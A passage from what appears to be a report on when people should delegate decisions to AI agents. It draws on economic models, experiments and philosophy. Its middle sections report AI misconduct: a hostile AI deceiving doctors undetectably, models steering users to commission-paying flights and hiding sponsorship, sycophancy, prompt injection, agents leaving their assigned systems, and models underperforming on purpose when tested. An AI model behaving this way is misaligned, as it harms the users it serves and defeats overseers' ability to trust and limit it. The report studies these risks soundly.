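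| Value Bob rules out | Average of the other two | Bob with Alice's aims | Bob with +4 | Bob with −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves shut |
| 8 | −1 | Leaves shut | Opens | Leaves shut |
| **Alice's expected payoff** | | **2.33** | **2.00** | **1.83** |

The aligned Bob earns Alice (5.5 + 1.5 + 0)/3, or about 2.33, so she should delegate to him and could pay him up to 0.33. The misaligned Bob earns her the average of 2.00 and 1.83, or about 1.92, so she does slightly better by deciding herself, even though he knows more than she does.

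Herrmann and colleagues reach the same verdict with a score that counts missed gains and avoided losses as well as money won and lost, where lower is better. They report −0.92 for Bob and −2.00 for Alice. However, their table of Bob's twelve possible situations gives −1.83, so he is much closer to being worth hiring than the reported score suggests.

Bob's misalignment harms Alice only when it changes what he does. If he got 0.5 more than she did from opening the box, he would still make the same choices as the aligned Bob. Any bonus below 1 or penalty below 1.5 would be harmless here, but with other boxes the same bonus might change his decision.

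If Alice doesn't know whether Bob is aligned or is the misaligned Bob of the example, she should delegate as long as there is at least a 20% chance that he is aligned, because the aligned Bob helps her much more than the misaligned one harms her. If the misaligned Bob were instead hostile, and opened the box only when he expected it to hurt her, she would average −0.33 by delegating to him. She would then need to be at least 87.5% sure that Bob was aligned. How likely Bob is to be misaligned therefore matters less than what a misaligned Bob would do.

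#### Limiting what a hostile agent can affect

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study an AI whose aim is either to help or to harm, when nobody can tell which. In their example, doctors know that a risky treatment will succeed for 40% of patients. They gain 1 for each patient they treat correctly and lose 1 for each they treat wrongly. The doctors give the AI a new fact that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and ask it how the fact relates to the need for treatment.

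In the best case, everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment, nobody in the larger group does, and the AI reports this. A hostile AI could instead claim that two-thirds of the larger group need it and nobody in the smaller group does. Because the larger group makes up 60% of patients, this claim implies that 40% of all patients need the treatment. That matches what the doctors already know, so they can't detect the lie, and they treat the entire larger group, none of whom need it. Comparing an AI's advice with known averages is therefore a weak safeguard.

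Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting the share of cases that the AI can influence. When the doctors know that 25% of patients need treatment, they can give the AI only a fact that separates 1% of patients from the rest. The AI can then cause at most 1% of patients to be treated wrongly. The limit also restricts how much a helpful AI can do. Ruth faces the same trade-off if she lets an agent manage only a tenth of her savings. This limits her loss if the agent's aims are bad, but she forgoes most of the gain if they are good.

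### Reach

An agent can be worth using even if it chooses no better than Ruth does. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob has access to those three plus two more. Both open any box whose contents average zero or more. Alice's boxes average 2, 0 and −1.67, so she leaves the third shut and earns 0.67 per box. Bob's two additional boxes average 2.5 and 5, which raises his earnings to 1.90 per box. Alice would therefore gain by paying Bob to act for her if his fee were less than 1.23 per box.

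For Ruth, the additional boxes might be fares on sites she has never heard of, or a refund she would never find time to pursue. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, expect agents to negotiate terms, challenge unfair charges and give ordinary people the kind of help that brokers and personal assistants now give mainly to the wealthy. But they report that many websites block agents, often without disclosing it, and that some companies, including Amazon, restrict automated access in their terms. If the cheapest fare is on a site that blocks her agent, Ruth can reach an option that the agent can't.

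Greater reach can also leave a person worse off. Bob can always leave a box shut at no cost, so extra boxes can't lose him money on average as long as he judges them correctly. An agent online doesn't always have that protection. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment with agents that traded on people's behalf, warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides text that makes an agent do something its user never wanted. If an agent visits 500 websites to save Ruth $20, when she would have visited perhaps four, it gives 500 strangers a chance to try this.

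### What the model assumes

Herrmann and colleagues assume that the person and the agent are both Bayesian, meaning that they revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, and that both choose whatever has the highest expected value. They acknowledge that real AI systems may not behave this way. A language model might choose a morning flight over an afternoon one, the afternoon flight over an evening one, and the evening flight over the morning one, or change its choice when Ruth rewords the question. Such a system has no fixed aim to compare with hers. Herrmann and colleagues reply that if broad delegation is hard to justify with orderly, well-understood agents, it must be harder to justify with opaque ones. That is a reasonable inference about delegating everything, but it does little to help Ruth estimate how a particular agent will treat her.

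The model also assumes that the odds are known. Alice knows what the box might hold and how likely each version of Bob is. Ruth has no such probabilities for her agent, and she doesn't know what situations it will meet. For repeated decisions, Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a person could try both delegating and deciding for herself, track the results, and shift towards whichever does better. They concede that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

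It also works only if she can tell how well she did, and Project Deal gives some reason to doubt that she can. Anthropic had AI agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees. In some rounds, it randomly gave people a strong or a weaker model. For the same item, the strong model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. Yet people rated the deals as about equally fair, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. The weaker agents lacked skill and had no bad aims, and the participants were volunteers at the company that makes the models. But if people don't notice that they have paid 20% too much, they are unlikely to notice an agent that overpays because its provider benefits.

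### Providers' commercial interests

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested language models on a task very close to Ruth's. Each model had to recommend one of two flights to a user. One flight cost nearly twice as much as the other and earned a commission for the company running the service. The company's instructions encouraged the model to favour that airline but didn't require it to. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, the rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to users who seemed well off 64.1% of the time and to those who seemed poor 48.6% of the time.

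These rates are high enough to outweigh a large advantage in accuracy. Suppose Ruth's agent can find a good flight on 95% of trips. Her break-even accuracy was 82%, so the agent stops being worthwhile if it books a worse, sponsored flight on more than about one in seven of the trips it would otherwise get right. An agent that books the sponsored flight 28% of the time when there is one would reach that point if half her trips had a sponsored alternative.

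A model that does well by one measure may do badly by another. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of those four to recommend the expensive flight, but in a separate test it failed to disclose sponsorship 98% of the time. GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory loan in 71% of tests where one was relevant to the user's request. All of these were simulations with models from 2025 or earlier, in which the companies had asked for favourable treatment. They show how readily models comply with such requests, but not how often companies make them.

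In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to pick a book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. They secretly made a random fifth of the books sponsored. On the search page, which listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that only displayed sponsored books first, and 61.2% with one instructed to persuade people to choose them. It was still 55.5% when the persuading chatbot came with a warning and clear "Sponsored" labels. When the chatbot tried to persuade people without labels, fewer than a quarter of them reported any bias.

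It is less clear that this harmed them. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone $1 in place of the book, and people who had faced persuasion were about as likely to keep their book as anyone else. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably no worse than the others, whereas a flight at twice the price is plainly worse. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes the related point, in its review of these studies, that a record of which product a model chose does not measure what the user gained or lost.

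Pattison and colleagues argue that the alternative to an agent is seldom neutral, since much of the web already steers people towards what makes money for its owners. This is a fair point about Ruth's own searches, which may also put flights that pay commission first. In the ebook experiment, though, people seemed to resist a biased search page far better than a persuasive chatbot, and an agent with standing authority would not need to persuade Ruth at all.

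Users have some defences. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a user request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in open-source models and to zero in the OpenAI models it tested, but people have to know to make the request. Labels may help an agent more than they help people. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes research in which shopping agents penalised items labelled "Sponsored" but favoured items that the shopping platform endorsed, which gives sellers a reason to pay for endorsements instead.

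A provider can't always remove the conflict by refusing adverts, either. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a struggle between publishers who want agents to display their adverts, providers who earn nothing from doing so, and users who don't want to see them. It suggests that publishers could share the revenue with providers, or that regulators could require agents to carry the adverts in return for access to the publishers' content. Sharing the revenue would give the provider of Ruth's agent a new reason to serve someone other than her, and regulation would require the agent to show her the adverts if it used the publishers' content.

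To judge an agent's aims, Ruth should look at cases where its provider gains from a choice that is worse for her. Its record on other trips is little help, because an agent that favours one airline will book the same flight as an impartial agent whenever that airline is also the best. She could give it a few trips for which she already knows the best fare and see whether it keeps choosing the same company over a better fare.

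### Misread instructions and sycophancy

An agent with no commercial bias can still pursue the wrong thing because Ruth described her aim poorly. If she asks for the cheapest flight to the wedding, she may get one that leaves at five in the morning and has a nine-hour layover. She assumed the agent would take her sleep into account. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) discusses the same fault at the design stage, when developers give a system an incomplete objective and it finds a way to score well without doing what they intended.

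In Project Deal, each agent worked from an interview of less than ten minutes and could not consult its user afterwards. One bought its user the same snowboard he already owned. The purchase suited his taste in a sense, but the agent didn't know he had the snowboard, which was so obvious to him that he hadn't thought to mention it. More detailed instructions do not always help. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no significant effect on what they paid as buyers, or on what they received as sellers once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices.

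Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or please their users, creates a different gap. Suppose share prices fall sharply and Ruth tells the agent to sell everything. She set up the arrangement partly to stop herself from doing this, and an adviser who cared about her savings would at least ask whether she was sure. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a sycophantic agent may fail to challenge, change or reject a bad request. They add that when work passes down a chain of agents, a small misunderstanding can pass down with it if each agent does as it is told. They want agents to stop and ask when a request is permissible but ambiguous.

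This sort of misalignment is hard to detect, because Ruth will probably like the agent that has it. A sycophantic system would also get a high satisfaction rating, so she needs other evidence, such as what has happened to her savings. Over time, an agent might instead bring her aims closer to its own, and then it is unclear whether her later approval should count.

### Agents that go beyond their task

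We have assumed so far that Ruth decides which choices the agent gets to make. But an agent may also take actions she never authorised, even in pursuit of the goal she gave it. For example, it might cancel a hotel booking to free up money for a better flight.

In 2026, leading AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had gone outside their assigned systems during testing, in some cases reaching other organisations' computers. Most of these agents were doing demanding technical tasks under unusual conditions, so the reports give no estimate of how often an AI agent that books travel would exceed its instructions. They do show that a capable agent may go outside its assigned systems even when people have told it what its task is or believe it has no access to anything else.

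Good behaviour in a trial is also weaker evidence than it might seem. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they cite experiments in which language models recognised that they were being tested or deliberately underperformed. An agent that books ten practice trips without a mistake might still act differently when booking real ones.

Overstepping also weakens the case for delegating to an imperfectly aligned agent. Ruth could accept an agent that cared a little about commission because she was giving it one kind of decision, in which that flaw would rarely matter. If the agent can reach her email, savings and medical records while booking a flight, it can make many more kinds of decision than she considered. That is closer to delegating everything, where almost any difference in aims is too much. Tomašev and colleagues therefore ask for clear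 roles and boundaries in any delegation. For the wedding trip, Ruth could give the agent a payment card with a $400 limit and no access to her other accounts.

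## How stakes and reversibility move the threshold

The break-even rule for comparing an algorithm with a person implies that the algorithm can be less accurate when the decision is more important, though most people would say it has to be more accurate. Ruth picks a good flight 80% of the time, and she values choosing for herself at $2 more than the effort she would save by delegating. If a good booking is worth only $10 more to her than a bad one, the algorithm has to be right 100% of the time. The required accuracy falls to 82% if the difference is $100, and to 80.2% if it is $1,000.

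This happens because the pleasure of choosing is worth a fixed $2 to Ruth. That is enough to justify choosing for herself when little depends on the booking, but when $1,000 depends on it, she should use whoever is more likely to get it right.

In Mateos-Garcia's Robohub article, the required accuracy depends on the ratio of penalty to reward, so multiplying both by ten leaves it unchanged. Yet he expresses the common opinion when he writes that nobody would want a "flaky robot" running a nuclear power station, though it might do for suggesting TV programmes. These cases differ in more than the size of the stakes. A mistake at the power station does vastly more harm than a correct decision does good, which matters if the alternative is to do nothing. Its operators are also highly trained, so an algorithm would have to beat a very high *h*. Neither point applies to Ruth's tablets if she has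 to take some dose and is only fairly good at setting it.

### When higher stakes raise the bar

The value of choosing may grow with the stakes. Ruth may hardly care who picks her sandwich but care a great deal who decides whether she has an operation. Suppose the value of choosing is always 5% of the difference in value between a right and a wrong choice, and delegating still saves her $3 worth of effort. The break-even accuracy is then 55% when the difference is $10, 82% when it is $100 and 84.7% when it is $1,000. It rises with the stakes but stays below 85%. It could go higher only if the value of choosing grew faster than the stakes.

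Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, asked participants for the odds at which two lotteries would be equally attractive to them, and then how much they would pay to choose between the two themselves. On average they offered to pay, even though choosing could not improve their prospects because they had just rated the lotteries as equal. They valued the right to choose more when the stakes and the risk were higher, but the experiment does not show whether that value rises as fast as the stakes when someone is choosing an operation.

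Fear of a catastrophe can also justify a higher threshold, but only if the algorithm's worst mistakes are worse than the person's. If both can make only the same mistake, Ruth is safer with whichever makes it less often, however much she fears it. But suppose she loses $2,000 in one year out of five when she manages her own savings. A program would lose $30,000 in one year out of 100 and nothing in the others. Her average loss is $400 a year and the program's is $300. She should still manage the money herself if losing $30,000 would be more than 20 times as bad for her as losing $2,000, perhaps because she would lose her home.

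The agent's attitude to risk also matters. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a cautious agent could protect a person from her worst outcomes. In their example, a box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225, and Alice leaves it shut because opening it would lose her 12.5 on average. Bob can rule out one of the values before he decides, so they conclude that Alice should hire him for a fee of 50. But the formula they use for his caution shrinks large losses as well as large gains, so he opens the box in one situation where Alice would expect to lose 25. He earns her about 23 on average, which is less than his fee. Ruth has good reason to want a cautious agent, but she should check how it treats large losses.

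Accuracy per decision also doesn't show whether mistakes repeat. If Ruth misjudges one dose in five at random, she will probably follow a high dose with a correct one. A program with the wrong setting for her kidneys could get every dose wrong for months. The two might be equally accurate over many patients, but a month of high doses can do more than thirty times the harm of a single high dose. Some penalties also arrive late. Mateos-Garcia gives the example of companies that advertised on YouTube and noticed only later that their adverts were running beside hate videos.

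Finally, when the stakes are high, failures are often rare, so Ruth has little evidence about them. A program that fails badly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 uses without a failure. If each failure costs her 40 cents, she can ignore that possibility. If each costs $50,000, a 1% failure rate costs her $500 per use on average, and 300 uses without a failure are not enough to rule out that rate.

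Being unsure how accurate a program is does not by itself give someone a reason to demand more of it, provided she faces the choice once and is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about the average result. Suppose Ruth thinks a booking agent is equally likely to be 75% or 95% accurate. Using it is worth $38 if it is 75% accurate and $58 if it is 95% accurate, for an average of $48. An agent she knew to be 85% accurate would be worth the same, and booking for herself is worth $45. Weak evidence can still count against the agent if she began with a low opinion of such programs, because it gives her little reason to change her mind. If she will face the choice again, she may also gain by finding out more before she commits.

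### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open while more can be learned. Economists developed the idea for decisions that permanently destroy something, in Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

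OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that, if kept for two periods, is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for the first period and clearing it in the second is worth 140. People who wait to find out whether it is valuable before deciding to clear it therefore get 320 or 140, instead of the 320 or 60 they would get by committing at the start to keeping it. Clearing it at the start gives up any chance of the 320.

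Waiting has option value only if the outcome is uncertain, at least one choice is irreversible, and waiting could reduce the uncertainty. Later economists found exceptions to the rule that irreversibility favours waiting, but *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the rule holds if information is worth more to someone with more options open.

Option value, the value of being able to learn more before deciding, varies a great deal. The OECD chapter describes a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. Respondents valued the chance to learn for another year at more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. In a study of forests in Costa Rica, by contrast, option value affected the decision much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

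### A two-period example

In an example made up for this report, Ruth can decide for herself or let a program decide in each of two periods. The program is good with probability *q*, in which case it gains her 10 per period over her own choices. Otherwise it is bad and loses her 10 per period. Observing it for one period reveals whether it is good or bad. How high does *q* have to be before she should delegate at the start?

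Suppose Ruth can revoke the delegation, and she can learn about the program only by using it. On average, the first period is worth 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 20*q* − 10. In the second period she keeps a good program and drops a bad one, which adds 10*q*. The total, 30*q* − 10, is above zero when *q* is more than 1/3, so she should try some programs that are more likely to be bad than good.

Now suppose she is locked in for both periods and would learn nothing by waiting. Delegating is worth 20*q* − 10 in each period, so it is worthwhile only if *q* is more than 1/2.

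If delegating locks her in but she could learn by waiting, she has a better alternative than never delegating. She can decide for herself in the first period and delegate later only if the program proves good, which is worth 10*q*. Delegating at once is worth 40*q* − 20, which is more only when *q* is above 2/3. When *q* is 0.6, for example, delegating at once gains 4 on average, but waiting gains 6.

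| | Only use teaches | Waiting teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth can revoke the delegation | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Ruth is locked in | 1/2 | 2/3 |

In the remaining case, she can revoke the delegation and would also learn by waiting. She then compares 30*q* − 10 with 10*q*, so the threshold is 1/2, the same as if there were nothing to learn. This fits the argument of *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* that uncertainty has no effect on when to make a fully reversible investment.

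#### Learning by use and learning by waiting

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, asks a similar question about society as a whole. If AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period but may do damage of 20, and the future counts as much as the present, his expression for the value of reversible adoption gives the same threshold of 1/3.

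Gans was responding to Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), who found in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that even a risk-neutral planner should adopt a transformative technology gradually. They assume that people learn about its harms over time, whether or not anyone uses it, and that some users may be unable to stop. Gans replies that if people can learn only by using AI, the case for delay is much weaker, and adopting sooner can be better because it reveals harms sooner. The two papers are closest to opposite corners of the table.

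Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when the possible damage is large, faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption. The damage it could do grows with its capabilities, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefit lies far ahead. Ruth's example shows a similar effect. If the second period counts five times as much as the first, the threshold for being locked in (bottom right of the table) rises from 2/3 to 6/7. But the threshold for a short trial (top left) falls from 1/3 to 1/7, because a trial now can bring five times the benefit later.

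#### Committing in part

Ruth could start by letting the program manage a tenth of her savings. If she can learn about the program only by using it, this trial is worthwhile when *q* is above 2/13, or about 15%, even if she is locked in for that tenth. It is also better than committing all her savings at the start unless *q* is above 2/3. *Information and the concept of option value* makes the more general point that some standard conclusions about option value change when people can commit only partly.

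In Gans's model, people learn much less from small trials. A planner who adopts AI at a tenth of full scale has a one-in-ten chance of detecting a harm. This assumption is reasonable for harms that appear only when many people use a technology. But Ruth's program probably makes much the same decisions with $1,000 as with $10,000, so she should learn nearly as much from a small account as from a large one.

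Ruth may still need more than one period. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn gradually, so each stretch without a disaster makes them more confident that none is coming. How quickly she should gain confidence depends on how often a fault would show. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the program has a serious fault. If the fault would show in half of all months, three clean months reduce that chance to 3%. If it would show in only one month out of 100, three clean months reduce the chance only to 19.5%.

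### What Ruth can undo

In the two-period example, revoking the delegation stops the program from deciding again but does not return the 10 that Ruth has already lost. If she could also recover the 10, she would risk nothing by trying the program, and any chance that it was good would justify a trial. If a bad program lost her 100 in the first period, the threshold would be 5/6, because she could dismiss the program only after the loss.

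Limiting the loss works like a partial refund. Suppose she can revoke a delegation but can learn about it only by using it. If a spending cap or insurance keeps the loss in a bad period to 5, the threshold for delegating falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

Ruth may also lose a skill or a relationship through disuse. It would take her less than a minute to stop an agent from answering her messages, but her friends may already have noticed that she no longer writes to them herself. Her four requests differ in all these respects.

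| Request | Undoing the result | Taking back the authority | Recovering what she let lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Often possible for a fee | Immediate | Little to recover |
| Savings | She can buy back her shares, but perhaps at a higher price | Easy, unless the provider charges an exit fee | Her knowledge of what she owns |
| Tablets | A high dose wears off, but a stroke may do permanent damage | From the next dose | Her sense of how her body reacts to a change |
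| Dating | She can end a relationship, but not unsend the messages | Immediate | The trust of people who thought she was writing |

Reversibility varies by degree within each column. According to the OECD chapter, people can replant a cleared forest, but the new one may look the same and still have different ecological features. If Ruth's agent sends her brother a curt message about the wedding, she can apologise and he will probably forgive her, though he may read her next message more carefully.

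#### Reversible one at a time

Sometimes a person can reverse each choice in a series but not their combined effect. Ruth can turn down one Friday's date and go on another a week later. But if she follows a matchmaking program for ten years and then decides that its recommendations were poor, she can't get those years back. A slightly high dose of a drug may do no harm on a single day but cause harm when repeated for several years. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools could face a similar problem with language models, because it may be impossible to remove them from secondary education even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

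The cost of leaving can build up in the same way. Suppose an agent saves Ruth $10 a month, but each month also adds $15 to the cost of replacing it, because more of her records and habits depend on it. After five years she has saved $600, and leaving would cost her $900. If she might have to leave only at that point, the arrangement is worthwhile only if the chance of leaving is below two-thirds. Because she would have little reason to object in any single month, she should treat the five years as one decision and apply the threshold for being locked in, even though she could cancel at any time.

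### The cost of waiting

In the example so far, Ruth loses only the first period's gains by waiting. But her own mistakes can be irreversible too. The OECD chapter describes the same difficulty in climate policy, where governments cannot recover money spent on controlling global warming, but also cannot reverse the warming that occurs while they wait for better evidence. If Ruth spends a year watching how a dosing program does for other people, she sets her own doses that year, and one of her mistakes could cause a stroke as permanent as one caused by the program.

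Suppose that if the program is good, a period of deciding for herself also does Ruth lasting harm worth 10, which the program would have prevented. When waiting would show her whether the program is good, the threshold for accepting being locked in then falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If the lasting harm is worth 30, the threshold falls to 1/3. The fact that a decision is irreversible is therefore not in itself a reason for Ruth to make it herself. She has to compare the permanent harm the program might do with the permanent harm she might do while she waits.

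Waiting also helps Ruth only if she learns from it. She could have the program recommend doses for a few months while her clinic keeps setting them, and compare the two. Mateos-Garcia suggests that organisations try unproven algorithms where mistakes do little harm, and move them to riskier work as they improve. Ruth can do this too, but she would learn little about an agent's judgement of tablets from its record with flights.

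Gans thinks testing before use works best when test conditions match real life, as they often do for medicines and physical products. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to what is being tested. For example, AI might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but it might also give them new ways to learn, and an early test could miss the longer-term effect. A dating program would be hard to test from its recommendations alone, since Ruth would have to meet some of the people it picked to know whether it chose well.

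## What is lost when a person does not choose

The flight example assumed that *v*, the value of choosing, was $5. Philosophers have tried to explain where this value comes from, and economists have measured how much money people give up to choose for themselves.

The explanations give different results for different decisions. Suppose Ruth has to find a wedding present for her brother, pick a route from the airport to the wedding, and choose between two treatments for her blood pressure, one of which works better but makes her tired.

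### Exercise, expression and recognition

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people exercise judgement only by making choices, and that judgement, like a muscle, improves with use. He thought that anyone who let the world choose their plan of life would need only an "ape-like" faculty of imitation. If he is right, a person who lets an algorithm choose can lose practice in using their judgement, even when it picks what they would have picked.

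Choosing her brother's present makes Ruth think about what he likes. Choosing a treatment makes her work out how much tiredness she would accept to lower her risk of a stroke, and she will probably face similar questions again as she gets older. Choosing the route mostly exercises her knowledge of roads, so Mill's argument has little force there.

In discussing software that carries out decisions, Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* similarly argues that people have to practise deliberating to stay good at it. But it adds that pilots who use an autopilot still know how to fly, and that people shift some of their judgement to setting rules and overseeing the machine. Ruth likewise uses some judgement when she tells her agent how long a layover she will accept.

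The loss Mill describes comes from delegating a great many choices, so his argument doesn't count against delegating any particular one, just as missing one run doesn't make anyone unfit. Ruth would therefore do better to look at what she still decides for herself in a typical month than to add a few dollars to *v* for every flight.

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), gives three reasons to want a result to depend on one's own choice. A person who chooses is more likely to get what she wants. Her choice can also express her tastes, judgement or feelings. And if other people take away a decision that adults normally make for themselves, they imply that she is not competent to make it.

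The break-even rule already includes the value to Ruth of getting what she wants, because *h*, her accuracy, measures this. She may know her brother's tastes better than any program, while a navigation app has better information about the traffic. Counting that value again in *v* would be double counting, so *v* should include only expression and recognition.

Expression matters most when she chooses her brother's present. An agent that had read all of his messages might find something he would like more, but part of the point of a present is that she thought about him. She could keep most of that personal thought by asking the agent for ten ideas and choosing one. Her choice of route expresses almost nothing, but her choice of treatment can express a lot, for example if she accepts a higher risk of a stroke to stay alert for work she loves.

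Karlan's *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making* describes a hypothetical program that uses data about similar patients to predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would prefer. For an unconscious patient, a good prediction would be far better than a guess. If the patient were awake and the program chose for her, the prediction might still be correct, but the choice would no longer express anything about her.

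Recognition matters most in the choice of treatment. Nobody thinks less of a driver who follows an app, but a clinic that picked Ruth's treatment without asking her would be treating her as unable to decide. If she asks the clinic's program to pick, nobody has slighted her. Recognition depends on having the choice, whether or not she makes it herself, so it counts heavily against imposing an algorithm on her and only slightly against her delegating to one.

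### When less choice is better

Gerald Dworkin argues in an essay in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) that more choice is not always better than less. Making a decision takes time and effort. A person with a choice also becomes responsible for the result, even if she leaves things as they are, and other people can pressure her to choose as they want.

Ruth gains nothing from seeing twelve routes that differ by two minutes. Her brother could spare her some worry by sending a list of presents, but a present chosen from it would lose most of what a present can express. Choosing between treatments brings responsibility. If she takes the weaker drug and has a stroke, her family may blame her in a way they wouldn't have if her doctor had offered only one treatment.

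Delegating a choice is more likely to relieve a person of the effort than of the responsibility. If a woman's software agent buys her brother a tactless present, he can fairly say that she could have chosen it herself. She also has to decide each time whether to use the agent, which is a decision she didn't have to make before.

### What people pay to keep control

How much people value control is hard to measure, because someone who insists on choosing may expect to choose better. The experiments below are designed to separate that expectation from the desire for control itself.

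Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, put participants in pairs. One person in each pair began with the right to choose a project and set the effort behind it, which determined its chance of success. She could pass this right to her partner, and she stated the minimum effort from the partner that would make her willing to do so. If she cared only about money, she would find keeping the right and passing it on at that level of effort equally attractive. Participants later valued the two resulting gambles with no decision attached to either, and on average they valued the gamble from passing on the right about 17% more. The large majority had therefore been turning down better gambles to keep the right to decide.

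In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet either on themselves answering a quiz question correctly or on a partner answering a different one correctly. Participants also estimated the chance of each. If they had wanted only to maximise their earnings, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, based on those estimates. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

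Participants can overestimate themselves. An earlier version of *The Control Premium* compared them with people who wanted only money and judged the odds correctly. Participants were 20% more likely to bet on themselves, but only 34% of that excess had to come from a wish for control. Overconfidence could explain the rest. If Ruth keeps booking her own flights because she overrates her skill, she has misjudged *h* and has not shown that she values choosing.

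Later experiments confirmed that people pay for control and examined why and how much. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested whether people in France and Japan were motivated by independence from others, power over them, or self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, and self-reliance was the only significant motive in either.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), recruited 1,422 people online. Each person made ten choices between pairs of lotteries. The top prize in one lottery changed between choices, so that the researchers could estimate the prize at which the person would find the two lotteries equally good. They then asked how much the person would pay to choose between those two lotteries instead of letting someone else choose. Choosing could not bring a better lottery, so any payment was for the choice itself.

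On average, people valued choosing at 5.0% of what the lotteries were worth, but 53.8% would pay to choose, 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 27.1% would pay not to choose. Errors in finding the two equal lotteries could explain some of this. Among the half of participants whose answers were highly consistent, however, such errors could account for less than 1% of the lotteries' value, and these participants valued choosing at 5.6% on average. A repeat with university students in a laboratory gave similar results.

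#### Whether the prices carry over to algorithms

In these experiments, the alternative to deciding for oneself was usually to let another person decide. When Freundt and colleagues replaced that person with a coin toss, the average price people paid to keep the decision fell by half. People may therefore have paid largely to stop someone else from deciding for them. This suggests that self-reliance wasn't the only motive, since a person who leaves a decision to a coin isn't relying on herself either, though the experiments used different tasks.

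A coin does not try to choose well, so it is a poor stand-in for an agent. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) tested delegation to an AI and to a human in hiring and forecasting tasks. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Both studies suggest that people give up control more readily to a machine than to a person, at least in tasks with a clear payoff.

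The table applies some of these percentages to Ruth's flight. Her own bookings are worth $40 each on average, she is right 80% of the time, and delegating saves her $3 worth of effort.

| Finding | Value of choosing | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Freundt and colleagues, average | $2.00 | 79.0% |
| The same, with a coin toss | $1.00 | 78.0% |
| People who would pay to choose (14% on average) | $5.60 | 82.6% |
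| People who would pay not to choose (9% on average) | −$3.60 | 73.4% |
| Owens and colleagues (8% to 15%) | $3.20 to $6.00 | 80.2% to 83.0% |

Where Ruth falls within this range matters more than the average. An agent that is right 78% of the time would suit someone who dislikes choosing but not someone who enjoys it. The conversion works only for decisions that resemble the experiments, and Freundt and colleagues warn that the value of choosing may depend heavily on context. Nobody in these studies was choosing a present for a brother, and in that case the value of choosing could easily be larger than any difference between the presents.

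### Whether a wish for control shows that control is valuable

People also pay for things that do them no good, so these prices don't prove that control is worth having. If they did, they would also prove that choosing is bad for the 27.1% who would pay to avoid it. Mill would say that some of those people are the ones who most need practice in choosing.

Willingness to pay is better evidence of some kinds of value than others. If Ruth enjoys planning trips, her willingness to pay is good evidence of that value, because enjoyment is worth about what she would give up for it. It is weak evidence of the value of exercising her judgement, since she may not notice her judgement getting worse. It is also weak evidence of the value of what she expresses by choosing a present for her brother, since much of that depends on what the present means to him.

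People can also believe they chose something when they did not. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* describes an experiment at Lund University in which participants picked the most attractive of several faces, and the experimenters then handed them a face they had not picked. Most did not notice and went on to explain why they had chosen it.

Cavalli also cites the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who hold that people flourish when they experience their actions as their own. If only the experience matters, an agent could preserve it by making Ruth believe that its choices were hers. Most people would object to that even if it worked, so they seem to want to make their own choices as well as to feel that they do. Freundt and colleagues found no relation between the price people put on choosing and their answers to standard questionnaires about how much control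 they feel they have.

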